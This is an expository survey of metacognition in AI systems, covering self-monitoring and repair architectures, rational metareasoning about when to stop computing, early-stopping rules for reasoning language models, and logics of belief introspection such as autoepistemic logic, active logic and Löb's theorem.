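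Q-learning can adapt to changes without help, but it may take a long time. A learner that has been avoiding a corner worth −10 will rarely discover that the corner is now worth 10. Even from a neighbouring square, it enters the corner only by a random move in the right direction. It moves at random 5% of the time, in one of four directions, so the probability is 0.05 × ¼, or 1 in 80.

Even simple versions of the loop improved the learner's recovery, and the relative benefit was greatest after the largest changes. After very small changes, doing little or nothing was often better. A drastic response could reduce performance, because a learner that discards everything it knows has to relearn what was still correct.

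This gives a condition for when monitoring is worthwhile. Let D be the number of real problems the monitor detects and V the average gain from responding to one. Let F be the number of false alarms and I the average loss from each. Leaving aside the cost of computation, the loop improves performance when

D × V > F × I

In a noisy environment, a sensitive monitor can do more harm than good, even if it never misses a real problem. For example, two real detections that gain 20 points each add 40 points, but ten false alarms that lose 5 points each subtract 50.

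A system can also detect an anomaly without knowing how to respond. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a learner that monitors its own stability and trusts its learning process less when that process becomes unstable. As stability improves, the learner gradually regains its trust and its capacity to learn. Holding back makes sense if the learner's feedback has become unreliable. But if the world has changed, as in the grid, the learner will follow an outdated policy for longer.

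### Learning what is normal

Anderson and Perlis wanted systems to have expectations for every action they take. A monitor can also learn what to expect by observing the system while it works properly.

Kennedy and Sloman's system does this in a training phase. For each event in its trace, it creates a detector whose weight is the share of cycles in which the event occurred. In operation, it raises an alarm if an event that occurred in every training cycle is missing. It then identifies the rule that should have produced the event and restores that rule from a backup. A later version also looks for unfamiliar activity. To avoid treating everything new as an attack, it responds only if performance has also dropped, for example if the agent's energy falls below the lowest level seen in training.

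CARINA keeps a profile of each of its cognitive functions while it runs. *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture*, by Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues, lists the profile's contents as the function's start and end times, active status, priority, inputs, outputs and trace. Nolte and colleagues add that CARINA learns how long each function usually takes, so an unusually slow one can count as a violation. One metacognitive cycle checks reasoning and another checks memory.

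Caro and colleagues tried this on a program that links people's complaints about their communities to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The program processed the answers of 15 Colombian students, using a memory of about 300 concepts. One student used the word *ratero* (thief), which was not linked to any goal, so the program could not classify the answer. The monitor traced this reasoning failure to a memory failure and recommended a deeper search. The program then searched synonyms of *ratero* and found one linked to Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions.

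Caro and colleagues conclude that two separate cycles work better than a single combined one, but the test doesn't establish that because it had no single-cycle version for comparison. It does show a complete diagnosis and repair, in a case where the missing link was easy to identify.

MIDCA combines learned expectations with explanations in the style of Meta-AQUA. Its D-track uses statistical models to compare current observations with a learned baseline, which takes relatively little computation. MIDCA starts the K-track only when the D-track finds an anomaly. The K-track then analyses the trace, looks for an explanation and creates a goal to correct the problem. This arrangement saves computation, but the K-track never examines faults that the D-track misses.

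MIDCA's traces also seem less detailed than Meta-AQUA's, and Nolte and colleagues could not find out how Meta-AQUA's pattern matching carries over to them. Caro and colleagues report that MIDCA does not reason about memory failures. They tried adding Meta-AQUA as a component, but the two programs are written in different programming languages, which made sharing memories between them very awkward.

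Recent systems built on neural networks often have a similar division of labour. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, calls the signal that takes little computation a cue and argues that we should judge it by the performance of the whole system. One of his examples turns written mathematics problems into equations and passes suspicious results to a more powerful language model. Its cues had a precision of only 0.488, so more than half of the results they flagged were not errors, yet the system reached an accuracy of 0.877. Cues this imprecise can't establish that a result is wrong, but they can work well for choosing which results to recheck, provided that the system has enough computing power to do so and rechecking seldom spoils a correct answer.

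### Evidence from comparisons

The most direct way to measure how much a monitor helps is to run the same system with and without it. Nolte and colleagues found such a quantitative test for only about 17 per cent of the architectures they reviewed. In five of the six cases, including Meta-AQUA, MIDCA and CARINA, the full system consistently did better than the simpler version.

The CARINA result comes from a tutoring program that recommends learning resources to students. The experimenters made more and more of the resources unavailable over several sessions, and compared the tutor's performance with and without a trace of its memory events. In one comparison, the tutor retrieved valid resources 98 per cent of the time with the trace and 71 per cent without.

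ACT-R was the exception. Researchers gave it a memory of past episodes, each recording the strategy it had used and whether it worked, but this generally made its performance worse on a problem-solving task. The memory helped only when the experimenters randomised the problems or made them smaller. This fits the grid-world results, where monitoring also helped most after a change, and suggests that monitoring adds little when a system's routine already works.

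We would learn very little from a comparison of this kind for some architectures. SCADS simulates how four- and five-year-olds discover quicker ways to add. It learns by varying its methods and analysing traces of earlier runs, so without the traces it would probably not learn at all. Its designers instead checked whether it discovered the same strategies as children. A good match supports SCADS as a model of children, but doesn't show that analysing traces is a better way to learn addition than some simpler method.

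None of the quantitative tests in the review compared one architecture with another, so we can't say whether Meta-AQUA's patterns work better than, say, MIDCA's two tracks. The settings were also very simple. MIDCA looked after plants on a 10-by-10 board in one experiment and controlled a light switch in another. Nolte and colleagues found only one real-world experiment, in which a robot played games at about the level of tic-tac-toe. Designers can anticipate most of what might go wrong in such simple settings, which probably makes diagnosis look easier than it is. Newer work has not solved this problem, as Shakarian still lists datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods among the field's needs.

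### Missing categories and wrong blame

Meta-AQUA can diagnose a failure only if its library contains a suitable pattern. If no candidate fits, the diagnosis ends in an impasse. Learned expectations can reveal more kinds of failure, since a monitor can detect that something is unusual without being able to classify it. But Kennedy and Sloman's original monitor checks only for events that occurred in every training cycle, so damage to a rule that fired in 95 per cent of cycles could go undetected.

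Even when a system detects a failure, it may identify the wrong cause, because different faults can produce the same symptom. Cox and Ram discuss this problem in the case of forgetting. If Meta-AQUA fails to retrieve an explanation, it may never have had that explanation, may have stored it under the wrong index, may have missed the cue that should have triggered retrieval, or may never have tried to retrieve it.

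Meta-AQUA first assumes that the item isn't in memory and sets a goal to acquire it. If it later finds the item, it can abandon that goal. Starting with a provisional diagnosis is sensible as long as the system finds any contrary evidence before it changes its knowledge in the wrong place.

Diagnosis is much easier when the system can check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Meta reasoning for predictive error correction* studies classifiers that build a prediction from a hierarchy of simpler concepts. A program might predict whether someone will repay a loan from its estimates of their income and debts. If the prediction is wrong, either estimate could be the cause. If the program can verify each estimate independently, it can find and repair the faulty concept without an unmanageable search.

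Meta-AQUA had a similar advantage in its experiments, because Tale-Spin's stories included all the explanations it needed. When it misunderstood why Lynn hit the ball, the next sentence of the story gave the real reason. An agent in an environment that doesn't supply explanations may learn only that its plan failed.

A system that correctly detects a wrong label may still not be able to identify the right one. Shakarian cites a theoretical result on classifiers that assign several labels, which shows that even a very accurate error detector may not lead to corrections that improve overall accuracy.

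### Too much trace, or too little

A trace that includes every step takes up storage and makes analysis slow, but a shorter one may leave out the step that caused the failure. Designers therefore combine small steps into larger events, discard events that seem unimportant, or do both. Metacat keeps only a few dozen events out of hundreds, although publications about it contain little detail on how it selects them. An architecture that Helgason described in 2013 replaces specific concepts with more general ones, such as "chair" with "physical object", and gradually forgets records that don't prove useful.

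Cox advised recording only enough detail to capture the causes of reasoning failures. To do this, a designer needs a good idea of what those causes will be. An unforeseen fault may therefore be missing from the recorded reasoning, just as it may be missing from a library of failure patterns.

### When the monitor is damaged

The methods described so far assume that the monitor works. Kennedy and Sloman's monitors watch each other because hostile software could attack a monitor as easily as any other part of the system. Their system has two object levels, each with its own meta level.

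Each meta level must first learn how the other normally behaves, including during a repair. A separate program therefore deliberately damages one side while the other is still in training. Otherwise, a monitor might detect its partner making a repair for the first time and be unable to determine whether this was normal.

With only two monitors, a meta level that is behaving abnormally cannot observe the other's attempts to repair it, so nothing checks whether the repair is going well. Kennedy and Sloman point out that checking it would require a third monitor.

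The trace needs protection as well, because even a sound monitor will reach false conclusions from a false record. Kennedy required that the monitoring process be unchangeable and that the object level have no influence over the traces it produces. A conventional program can come close to this by having separate code write the log, but an agent that relies on a language model's written account of its own reasoning can't, because the same model does the task and writes the account.

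## Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost

Reviewing a trace takes time, as does any other reasoning an agent does before acting. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book published the same year. They treat computations as actions, each worth performing if the expected improvement in the agent's next choice outweighs the time the computation takes.

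### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent has to choose one action. It has an estimate of each action's utility, a number for how good the outcome would be. If it stops thinking now, it takes the action with the highest estimate, which we can call α. If it first performs a computation c, its estimates may change, and it may choose a different action, α_c. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises how Russell and Wefald's book divides the value of the computation into a benefit and a time cost:

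V(c) = E[U(α_c) − U(α)] − TC(c)

Here U is utility, TC(c) is the cost of the time c takes, and E is an average over the computation's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose an agent estimates one action at 10 and another at 8. A computation has a 0.3 chance of revealing that the second action is worth 14, in which case the agent switches and gains 14 − 10 = 4. Otherwise the first action remains the best and the agent gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the computation is worth performing if the resources it uses are valued at 1, but not if they are valued at 1.5.

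Only results that would change the choice contribute to the gain. A computation showing that the second action was worth exactly 9 would remove all uncertainty about that action but add no value, because the agent would still take the first. Learning that the first action was worth only 5 would be valuable, because the agent would switch to the second and do better by 3. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes this distinction between information and value precise by showing that the information a computation provides equals its one-step value under one particular measure of loss, but not in general.

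Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, turns the formula into a procedure. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then takes the action that looks best. He tested this on the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that can't affect the result. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions. With alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample, and the count leaves out the work of estimating each computation's value. But because the difference is sixty-fold, Russell's program could do much more work per position than alpha-beta and still do less in total.

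### Performance profiles

To apply the procedure, an agent has to predict what more thinking will achieve. This is easiest with an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever the agent interrupts it and usually improves that answer with more time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several such algorithms. A common tool is the performance profile, which gives the quality of the answer as a function of running time. Designers usually estimate it from many earlier problems.

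Suppose a route planner typically saves a delivery firm £100 if it plans for one minute, £150 if it plans for two and £160 if it plans for three. If each minute of delay costs the firm £20, the planner should stop after two minutes, because a third would save only £10 more.

Dividing computing time among several problems is harder. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. With five hours of computing time, the company does best by spending three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units in total. With six hours, the best plan is completely different: the company should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units.

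This can happen because the benefits of thinking don't always diminish steadily. Many algorithms have a setup phase in which the answer doesn't improve. Others run out of one kind of improvement, then make progress again by switching to another. An agent that looked only at the next minute would give up during the setup phase.

### Why agents have to approximate

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding how to divide time among anytime algorithms is NP-complete, even if the agent can predict every performance profile perfectly. So with every known method that solves all cases, the work grows explosively as the problem gets larger. The problem becomes tractable if extra time always brings diminishing returns.

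Planning which tests to run is harder when their results are uncertain. In another example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may contain gold (worth 5), silver (3) or copper (2). Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. Testing for silver takes three, and each of the other tests takes two. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold, since finding copper would no longer change its choice. If there isn't, it should test for copper. Because the best second test depends on the first result, the number of possible plans multiplies with every test. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that finding just the best first test is NP-hard, even when each option allows at most one test with two possible results.

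The usual shortcut is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) calls this the myopic policy and points out that it tends to stop too early, because changing which action the agent prefers often takes more than one computation.

A change to the first example shows why. The agent again estimates its actions at 10 and 8, but the second is now worth 14 if it passes two independent checks and 6 if it fails either. Each check has an even chance of passing and costs 0.2. If the first check passes, the estimate for the second action rises to 10, which only ties with the first action. If it fails, the estimate falls to 6. Neither result improves the choice, so the myopic policy gives the check no value and stops. But there is a one in four chance that both checks pass, in which case the agent gains 4 by switching to the second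 action, so together the checks are worth 1 on average. The second check is needed only if the first passes, so the average cost is 0.3. By stopping, the agent misses an expected net gain of 0.7.

The myopic policy can stop too early, but Hay and colleagues proved that it never computes when the optimal policy would stop. The fuller definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this error by counting the benefit and cost of everything the agent would go on to compute, assuming it continued optimally. But to use that definition exactly, the agent would have to solve the whole planning problem that the myopic policy was meant to avoid.

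An optimal agent can occasionally compute for so long that the total cost exceeds what the decision is worth, so capping computation at that value isn't optimal either. Hay and colleagues give the example of a choice between an action with a known success rate of one half and another whose rate is either one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the second action. If it has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, the evidence cancels out and only the time used has changed. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile now. However, the agent's average number of computations can't exceed the gain from perfect information divided by the cost of each computation.

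Estimating the value of a computation takes computation, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate it, which leads to the same regress as with monitors. Designers end the regress by choosing in advance an estimate that takes little computation. Russell's Othello program, for example, looked up many of its probability calculations in precomputed tables. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, concede that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their program still beat alpha-beta while examining far fewer positions, which suggests that a crude estimate can be good enough if the alternative is to search everything to the same depth.

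### Signals for stopping a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Every token of the chain costs money and time. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), by De Sabbata and colleagues, applied the value of computation to the training of such models. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reward they used:

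R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, z the chain of reasoning, l(z) its length in tokens and γ the penalty per token. If a chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is log 4, or about 1.39. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a chain of 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.89, while one of 2,000 tokens gets −0.61. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easier problems. But the reward can't be calculated without the correct answer, which isn't available when the model is in use, so a rule for when to stop has to use some other signal.

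Many stopping rules use provisional answers. To get one, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, copy the reasoning so far, close it with the marker that ends a chain, add the words "Final answer:" and let the model complete the line. In one example, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens about a problem on two people's ages, whose correct answer is 109. Its provisional answers were 99 at the start and after 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 onwards. This is a performance profile for a single question, and it shows that the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer. But a program that stopped as soon as two successive answers agreed would have stopped after 128 tokens and returned the wrong answer, 99.

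Some rules use the model's confidence in its provisional answer instead of agreement. PUMA, the method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), looks for steps that only repeat established conclusions. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a predictor to detect that the final answer has already appeared in the chain. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) has the model judge whether its own reasoning is sufficient.

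The papers that introduce these methods tend to report good results. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports saving an average of 26.2 per cent of tokens with no loss of accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a probe to find the point where the answer is settled, and saves 26 per cent of tokens while keeping 98 per cent of full accuracy. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a similar probe saves 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B while losing less than 2 per cent in accuracy.

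### Does self-monitoring beat a fixed limit?

An operator could also save tokens without self-evaluation by cutting off the reasoning at the same length for every question. Dong and colleagues compared such a limit with a learned stopping rule on 15 model-benchmark pairs. The rule checks the model's provisional answer at up to 14 points and decides whether to stop based on the answer's confidence and stability, the length of the reasoning, and the frequency of words such as "wait".

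They tuned both methods to lose at most 5 per cent of questions, where a lost question is one the model got wrong by stopping early but would have answered correctly if it had finished reasoning. They also trained the rule to predict whether stopping would lose the question, not whether the current answer was right. This fits Russell and Wefald's theory, since more reasoning is worth nothing if the model will be wrong either way. On mathematics with the Qwen3 models, the rule's token savings were 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points higher than those of the same classifier trained to predict correctness.

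The results for Qwen3-32B show how much depends on the task:

| Benchmark | Tokens saved by fixed limit | Tokens saved by learned rule | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 18.3% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
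| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

Across all 15 combinations, the learned rule saved 22.7 per cent on average and the fixed limit 20.5 per cent. Rules based on a single signal did worse. Even when Dong and colleagues could choose among four such rules, the fixed limit saved more in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet the 5 per cent target only with a very cautious threshold, which stops the thinking early on few questions.

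The fixed limit does well on MMLU-Pro because the models get many of those questions wrong anyway, and it cuts all the long ones short at no risk. On GPQA-Diamond, some correct answers appear only after about 6,000 tokens. A fixed limit has to allow that many tokens on every question, while the learned rule can stop sooner on others.

The checks themselves also use tokens. If the software can reuse the reasoning it has already processed, checking at every point adds only 0.8 to 7.2 per cent to the reasoning tokens. If it has to send the reasoning to the model again each time, the learned rule loses its advantage in mathematics once a re-sent token costs somewhere between 2.6 and 7.9 per cent as much as a generated one. Checking less often reduces this overhead but misses chances to stop. With two checkpoints instead of 14, the saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B falls from 50.6 to 23.7 per cent.

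### Poor stopping decisions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods on five fairly small open models, with much less encouraging results. Most methods failed most often by stopping too early. On mathematics and science, PUMA reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 80.2 to 65.1 per cent, but that of gpt-oss-20b by only 2.5 points. TERMINATOR reduced one model's accuracy from 76.6 to 28.6 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues had retrained TERMINATOR, so the original version might do better.

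Asking the model directly whether it had reasoned enough was no safer. With DTSR-1, a method that does this, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.9 per cent on the same benchmarks, compared with 46.9 per cent with no reasoning and 80.2 per cent with full reasoning.

On tests of factual accuracy, some stopping rules did worse than having the model answer immediately. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4 per cent when it answered immediately, but 46.5 per cent with DEER and 45.9 per cent with EntroCut, two rules that monitor the model's confidence or uncertainty. Both rules also used more tokens.

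Reasoning for longer can also do harm. In Russell and Wefald's framework, an agent with sound estimates never expects more computation to worsen its choice, leaving aside the time it takes, because it can always keep its original choice. But reasoning models sometimes abandon a correct answer. For example, gpt-oss-20b correctly accepted two options in a question, then thought of a possible exception for trade secrets and dropped one of them. With the model R1-Qwen3-8B, 20.6 per cent of later attempts on one factuality benchmark failed after an earlier attempt had succeeded, compared with 1.6 per cent on a mathematics benchmark.

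Some of these reversals are random variation in a model's answers. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points. The average drop between an earlier point and a later one was about 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would produce. This effect is modest, and stopping early to avoid it will rarely help unless the stopping rule chooses the moment well.

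Nguyen and colleagues estimate how accurate a model could be if it always reasoned for the right length. For each question, they pick the shortest of 12 reasoning lengths that gives a correct answer, which raises gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4 to 89.4 per cent. No real rule could make this selection, since it requires knowing the correct answers, and some of the gain must come from lucky guesses among the 12 attempts.

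A stopping policy that works on one task may also fail on another. When Dong and colleagues tuned policies on one benchmark and used them on another, the policies lost more than the permitted 5 per cent of questions in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Retuning on the new benchmark brought every pair within the limit, but it required new questions with known answers.

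## What a reasoner can establish about its own beliefs

Before an agent looks something up, it should check whether it already knows the answer. Logicians treat this kind of introspection as inference about one's own beliefs, and much of their work concerns two principles. Positive introspection means that if I believe p, I believe that I believe it. Negative introspection means that if I do not believe p, I believe that I do not. Writing B for "I believe", we get:

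- Positive introspection: Bp → BBp
- Negative introspection: ¬Bp → B¬Bp

Negative introspection is harder than positive introspection because the agent has to establish that a belief is missing, instead of just noticing one that it has.

### Moore's autoepistemic logic

Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International, believed that he had no older brother. He assumed that he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knew of none. His parents had never told him that he had no older brother, and he hadn't inferred it by weighing evidence. Moore called his reasoning autoepistemic. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) presents the logic he built to model it.

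In this logic, the beliefs of an ideally rational agent form a set T that meets three conditions:

- T contains everything that follows logically from its members.
- If p is in T, then Bp is in T.
- If p is not in T, then ¬Bp is in T.

Let h stand for "I have an older brother". Moore's assumption is h → Bh, meaning that if I have an older brother, I believe that I do. Suppose that nothing else the agent believes implies h. Then h is not in T, so ¬Bh is in T. Together, ¬Bh and the assumption imply ¬h, so the agent concludes that it has no older brother.

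Moore contrasts this with guessing that he is an eldest son because most MIT graduates are. That guess could be wrong even if the statistic is right, whereas the conclusion that he has no older brother can be wrong only if a premise is. But the premise that he would know about an older brother may well be wrong. For example, a man's parents might have given up a son for adoption before he was born without ever telling him.

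If T is consistent, the agent makes no mistakes about its own beliefs. For example, it can't believe Bp without believing p, because if p were not in T, ¬Bp would be, and that would contradict Bp. The agent can still be wrong about the world. Suppose its only premises are "if I don't believe Ann has the key, Ben has it" and "if I don't believe Ben has the key, Ann has it". Moore and colleagues show that premises of this form support two stable sets of beliefs. In one the agent believes that Ann has the key, in the other it believes that Ben does, and in both it is right about what it believes.

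### Why negative introspection is hard

Moore's agent has unlimited time and memory, and it needs them to find out what its beliefs do not imply. Suppose its beliefs are sentences of first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some objects, such as "everything that flies has wings". A program could test whether a sentence p follows from these beliefs by generating every possible proof, shortest first, and stopping if it reaches a proof of p.

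If p follows, the program will eventually find a proof. If p doesn't follow, the program may run forever. Even a million failures don't show that no proof exists, because the next attempt might succeed. A better program could settle some of these cases, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can settle all of them. No program can therefore carry out Moore's third condition for first-order beliefs in general. A real agent has to stop searching at some point, and deciding when means weighing the value of more computation against the time and resources it uses.

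Moore worked out his logic for propositional beliefs, which combine whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". A program can test whether p follows from such beliefs by checking every combination of true and false, although the number of combinations doubles with each additional statement. Even in this simpler setting, the agent can't apply the three conditions one after another. If it concludes something from not believing p and later derives p, it loses its grounds for the earlier conclusion. Moore's conditions describe the finished set of beliefs but don't provide a procedure for reaching it.

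### Limited reasoners

Kurt Konolige studied agents that do not draw every logical conclusion from their beliefs. *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection* (Konolige, 1985) aimed to describe a robot's knowledge of its own beliefs and to provide an effective way of giving robots that knowledge. In his deduction model, an agent has some initial beliefs and a set of inference rules, and it believes everything that those rules can produce. The rules may be incomplete, so an agent might believe "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet", but lack the rule it needs to conclude that it isn't raining. The agent would then be right to report that it does not believe this conclusion, even though the conclusion follows from its beliefs.

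Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, point out that the deduction model doesn't allow negative introspection, because its rules derive new beliefs from existing ones and can't take the absence of a belief as a premise. They argue that Konolige's account of introspection therefore has to rely on machines that can query themselves, which deduction rules alone can't represent.

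Kaplan and Schubert build their own model around such a machine. An agent believes a sentence if its machine answers "yes" to it, and the machine must answer every query in finite time. The machine represents only what the agent can tell without effort. Most people can say at once whether 12 is prime, but have to work out whether 97 is. To determine whether the agent lacks the belief p, the machine queries itself about p and reverses the answer.

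Negative introspection is now easy because a "no" means only that the machine does not readily confirm p. The proposition may still follow from what the agent has learned. For example, a person can truthfully report not yet believing that 97 is prime and then prove it a minute later.

An outsider can't always reproduce the result by simulation, because the simulation may lack facts that the reasoner has. Suppose Ann works like a simple machine that confirms only what somebody has told it. Ben knows she has learned that the bakery is open, so he gives an identical machine this fact and asks it about the market. It reports that it does not believe the market is open, and Ben concludes that Ann would report the same. He could be wrong, because somebody may also have told Ann that the market is open.

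### Active logic

*Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) avoids the search for a non-existent proof by asking whether the agent has derived p so far. Its approach, step-logic, later developed into active logic. The agent reasons in numbered steps and has a finite set of beliefs at each one. To find out whether it believed p at step 5, it looks through the set for that step.

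At each step, the agent determines what it did not know at the previous step. If it added "I don't know p" to its beliefs at step 5, it would change the set it was describing, so it concludes at step 6 that it did not know p at step 5. Any finite set of beliefs leaves out infinitely many sentences, so the agent draws such conclusions only about sentences that already appear as parts of its beliefs.

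For the brother problem, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis give the agent this premise:

(Now(t) ∧ ¬K(t − 1, h)) → ¬h

Here Now(t) means that the current step is t, and K(t − 1, h) means that the agent knew h one step earlier. If the agent does not know at step 5 that it has a brother, it notes at step 6 that it did not know, and concludes at step 7 that it has no brother.

They also tried a case in which the agent has enough information to work out that it does have a brother, but hasn't yet done so. If it starts at step 5, its reasoning goes as follows:

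| Step | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|
| 5 | It starts with the premise above, "my parents have two sons" and "if so, I have a brother" |
| 6 | "I have a brother" and "at step 5, I did not know that I have a brother" |
| 7 | "I have no brother", based on its ignorance at step 5 |
| 8 | "At step 7, I held two contradictory beliefs" |
| 9 | It drops both beliefs, but derives "I have a brother" again from the facts about its parents |

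The agent doesn't go back to believing "I have no brother", because it could only do so if it had recently not known about a brother, and it has known about him since step 6. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an agent that believed all the consequences of its beliefs would believe every sentence by step 7.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept substantial limitations in exchange for this. The agent's knowledge of what it doesn't know is always slightly out of date, and it may still derive p a few steps later. It may also hold contradictory beliefs for a while. If a contradiction comes from the agent's initial beliefs, dropping the two conflicting conclusions doesn't remove the cause.

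Logically equivalent premises can also lead the agent to different conclusions. Suppose we rewrite the premise as the equivalent Now(t) → (¬K(t − 1, h) → ¬h). The agent can then detach the second half and store "if I did not know h at step 5, then ¬h". It will always be true that the agent did not know h at step 5, so it keeps concluding that it has no brother even after learning that it has one.

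In *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, Drapkin and Perlis state that whether an agent has proved a formula by a given step is decidable, at least for the simple propositional agent they studied, although whether an agent will ever prove a formula is undecidable in first-order logic. They also describe how an agent can go wrong by ignoring this difference. Two agents have to find out whether a conclusion is true, but each works out that the other can derive it, assumes the other has already done so, and stops trying.

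### Self-reference and Löb's theorem

Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues that an intelligent reasoner should be able to represent the fact that it has a false belief, and that a language that can refer to its own sentences is desirable for this. But complete introspection is impossible in such a language. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If an agent that meets Moore's conditions believes S, then by positive introspection it believes that it believes S, which contradicts S. If it doesn't believe S, then by negative introspection it believes that it doesn't, which is S itself. The agent's beliefs are inconsistent in either case.

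The mathematician Martin Löb used a similar sentence to prove a limit on what a formal theory can establish about its own proofs. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can list, with enough arithmetic to encode its own sentences and proofs as numbers. Let □p be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves p". Löb's theorem requires three conditions:

- If T proves p, then T proves □p.
- T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
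- T proves □p → □□p.

Under these conditions, **if T proves □p → p, then T proves p**.

The proof uses a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then p". Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, and combining the two gives a proof of p. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves p". By assumption, T also proves "if T proves p, then p", so it proves "if T proves S, then p". This is equivalent to S, so T proves S. T then also proves that it proves S, and therefore proves p.

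The sentence □p → p means that if a theory T proves p, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway, so it can't establish in advance that everything it proves will be true. For example, if T proved □p → p where p is "0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's result that such a theory can't prove its own consistency.

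This also limits negative introspection. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so to prove that there is even one sentence it doesn't prove, T would have to prove its own consistency. Perlis notes in *Autocircumscription* that, by the work of Gödel and Löb, a consistent theory cannot, under very general conditions, prove of any sentence that it is not one of the theory's theorems. This differs from undecidability, which rules out a single method that works for every sentence, because here the theory fails on each sentence individually.

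Löb's theorem is compatible with T being reliable and with someone having good reason to trust it. A stronger theory can often prove that T's theorems are true, but it can't do the same for its own theorems, which leads to a regress like the one with monitors. For any particular p and any fixed length limit, such as a million symbols, T can also prove that if p has a proof in T shorter than the limit, then p. This works because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. Either one of them proves p, or T can prove that none does, though the check might take impossibly long.

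The theorem also has no bearing on evidence from a track record, such as a test of a language model's calibration.

### Breuer's limit on self-measurement

Löb's theorem applies to formal theories. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that no physical observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

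Suppose a machine has three bits of memory, two of which belong to its monitor. The machine has eight possible states and the monitor has only four, so at least two states of the machine must leave the monitor in the same state. Adding a bit to the monitor doesn't help, because it also adds one to the machine.

A monitor rarely needs to distinguish every state. For example, it needs only one bit to record whether a memory search succeeded, however large the rest of the machine is. Breuer's limit also does not apply to an outside instrument, such as the software researchers use to record a neural network's activations.

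### Knowing enough to act

The computer scientist John McCarthy was interested in what a robot would need to know about itself for ordinary tasks. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) defines a program's consciousness of itself as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. In a version revised up to 2002, he counts information as conscious if the robot can observe it. Observing this information gives the robot further knowledge about it, which he calls introspective knowledge. He sketched parts of a logical language for representing such facts, but noted that programs with much of this ability did not yet exist.

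One of McCarthy's main requirements is that a robot be able to conclude that its memory can't settle a question, and then look for the answer elsewhere. In a simple example from Moore and colleagues, an agent that wants to phone someone must know the number as well as be able to dial, and if it doesn't know the number, it can plan to look it up. Goldberg and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *The overlooked role of self-agency*. If someone asks a robot whether there is milk in the fridge, "I don't know" is of little use unless the robot also knows that it could easily find out.

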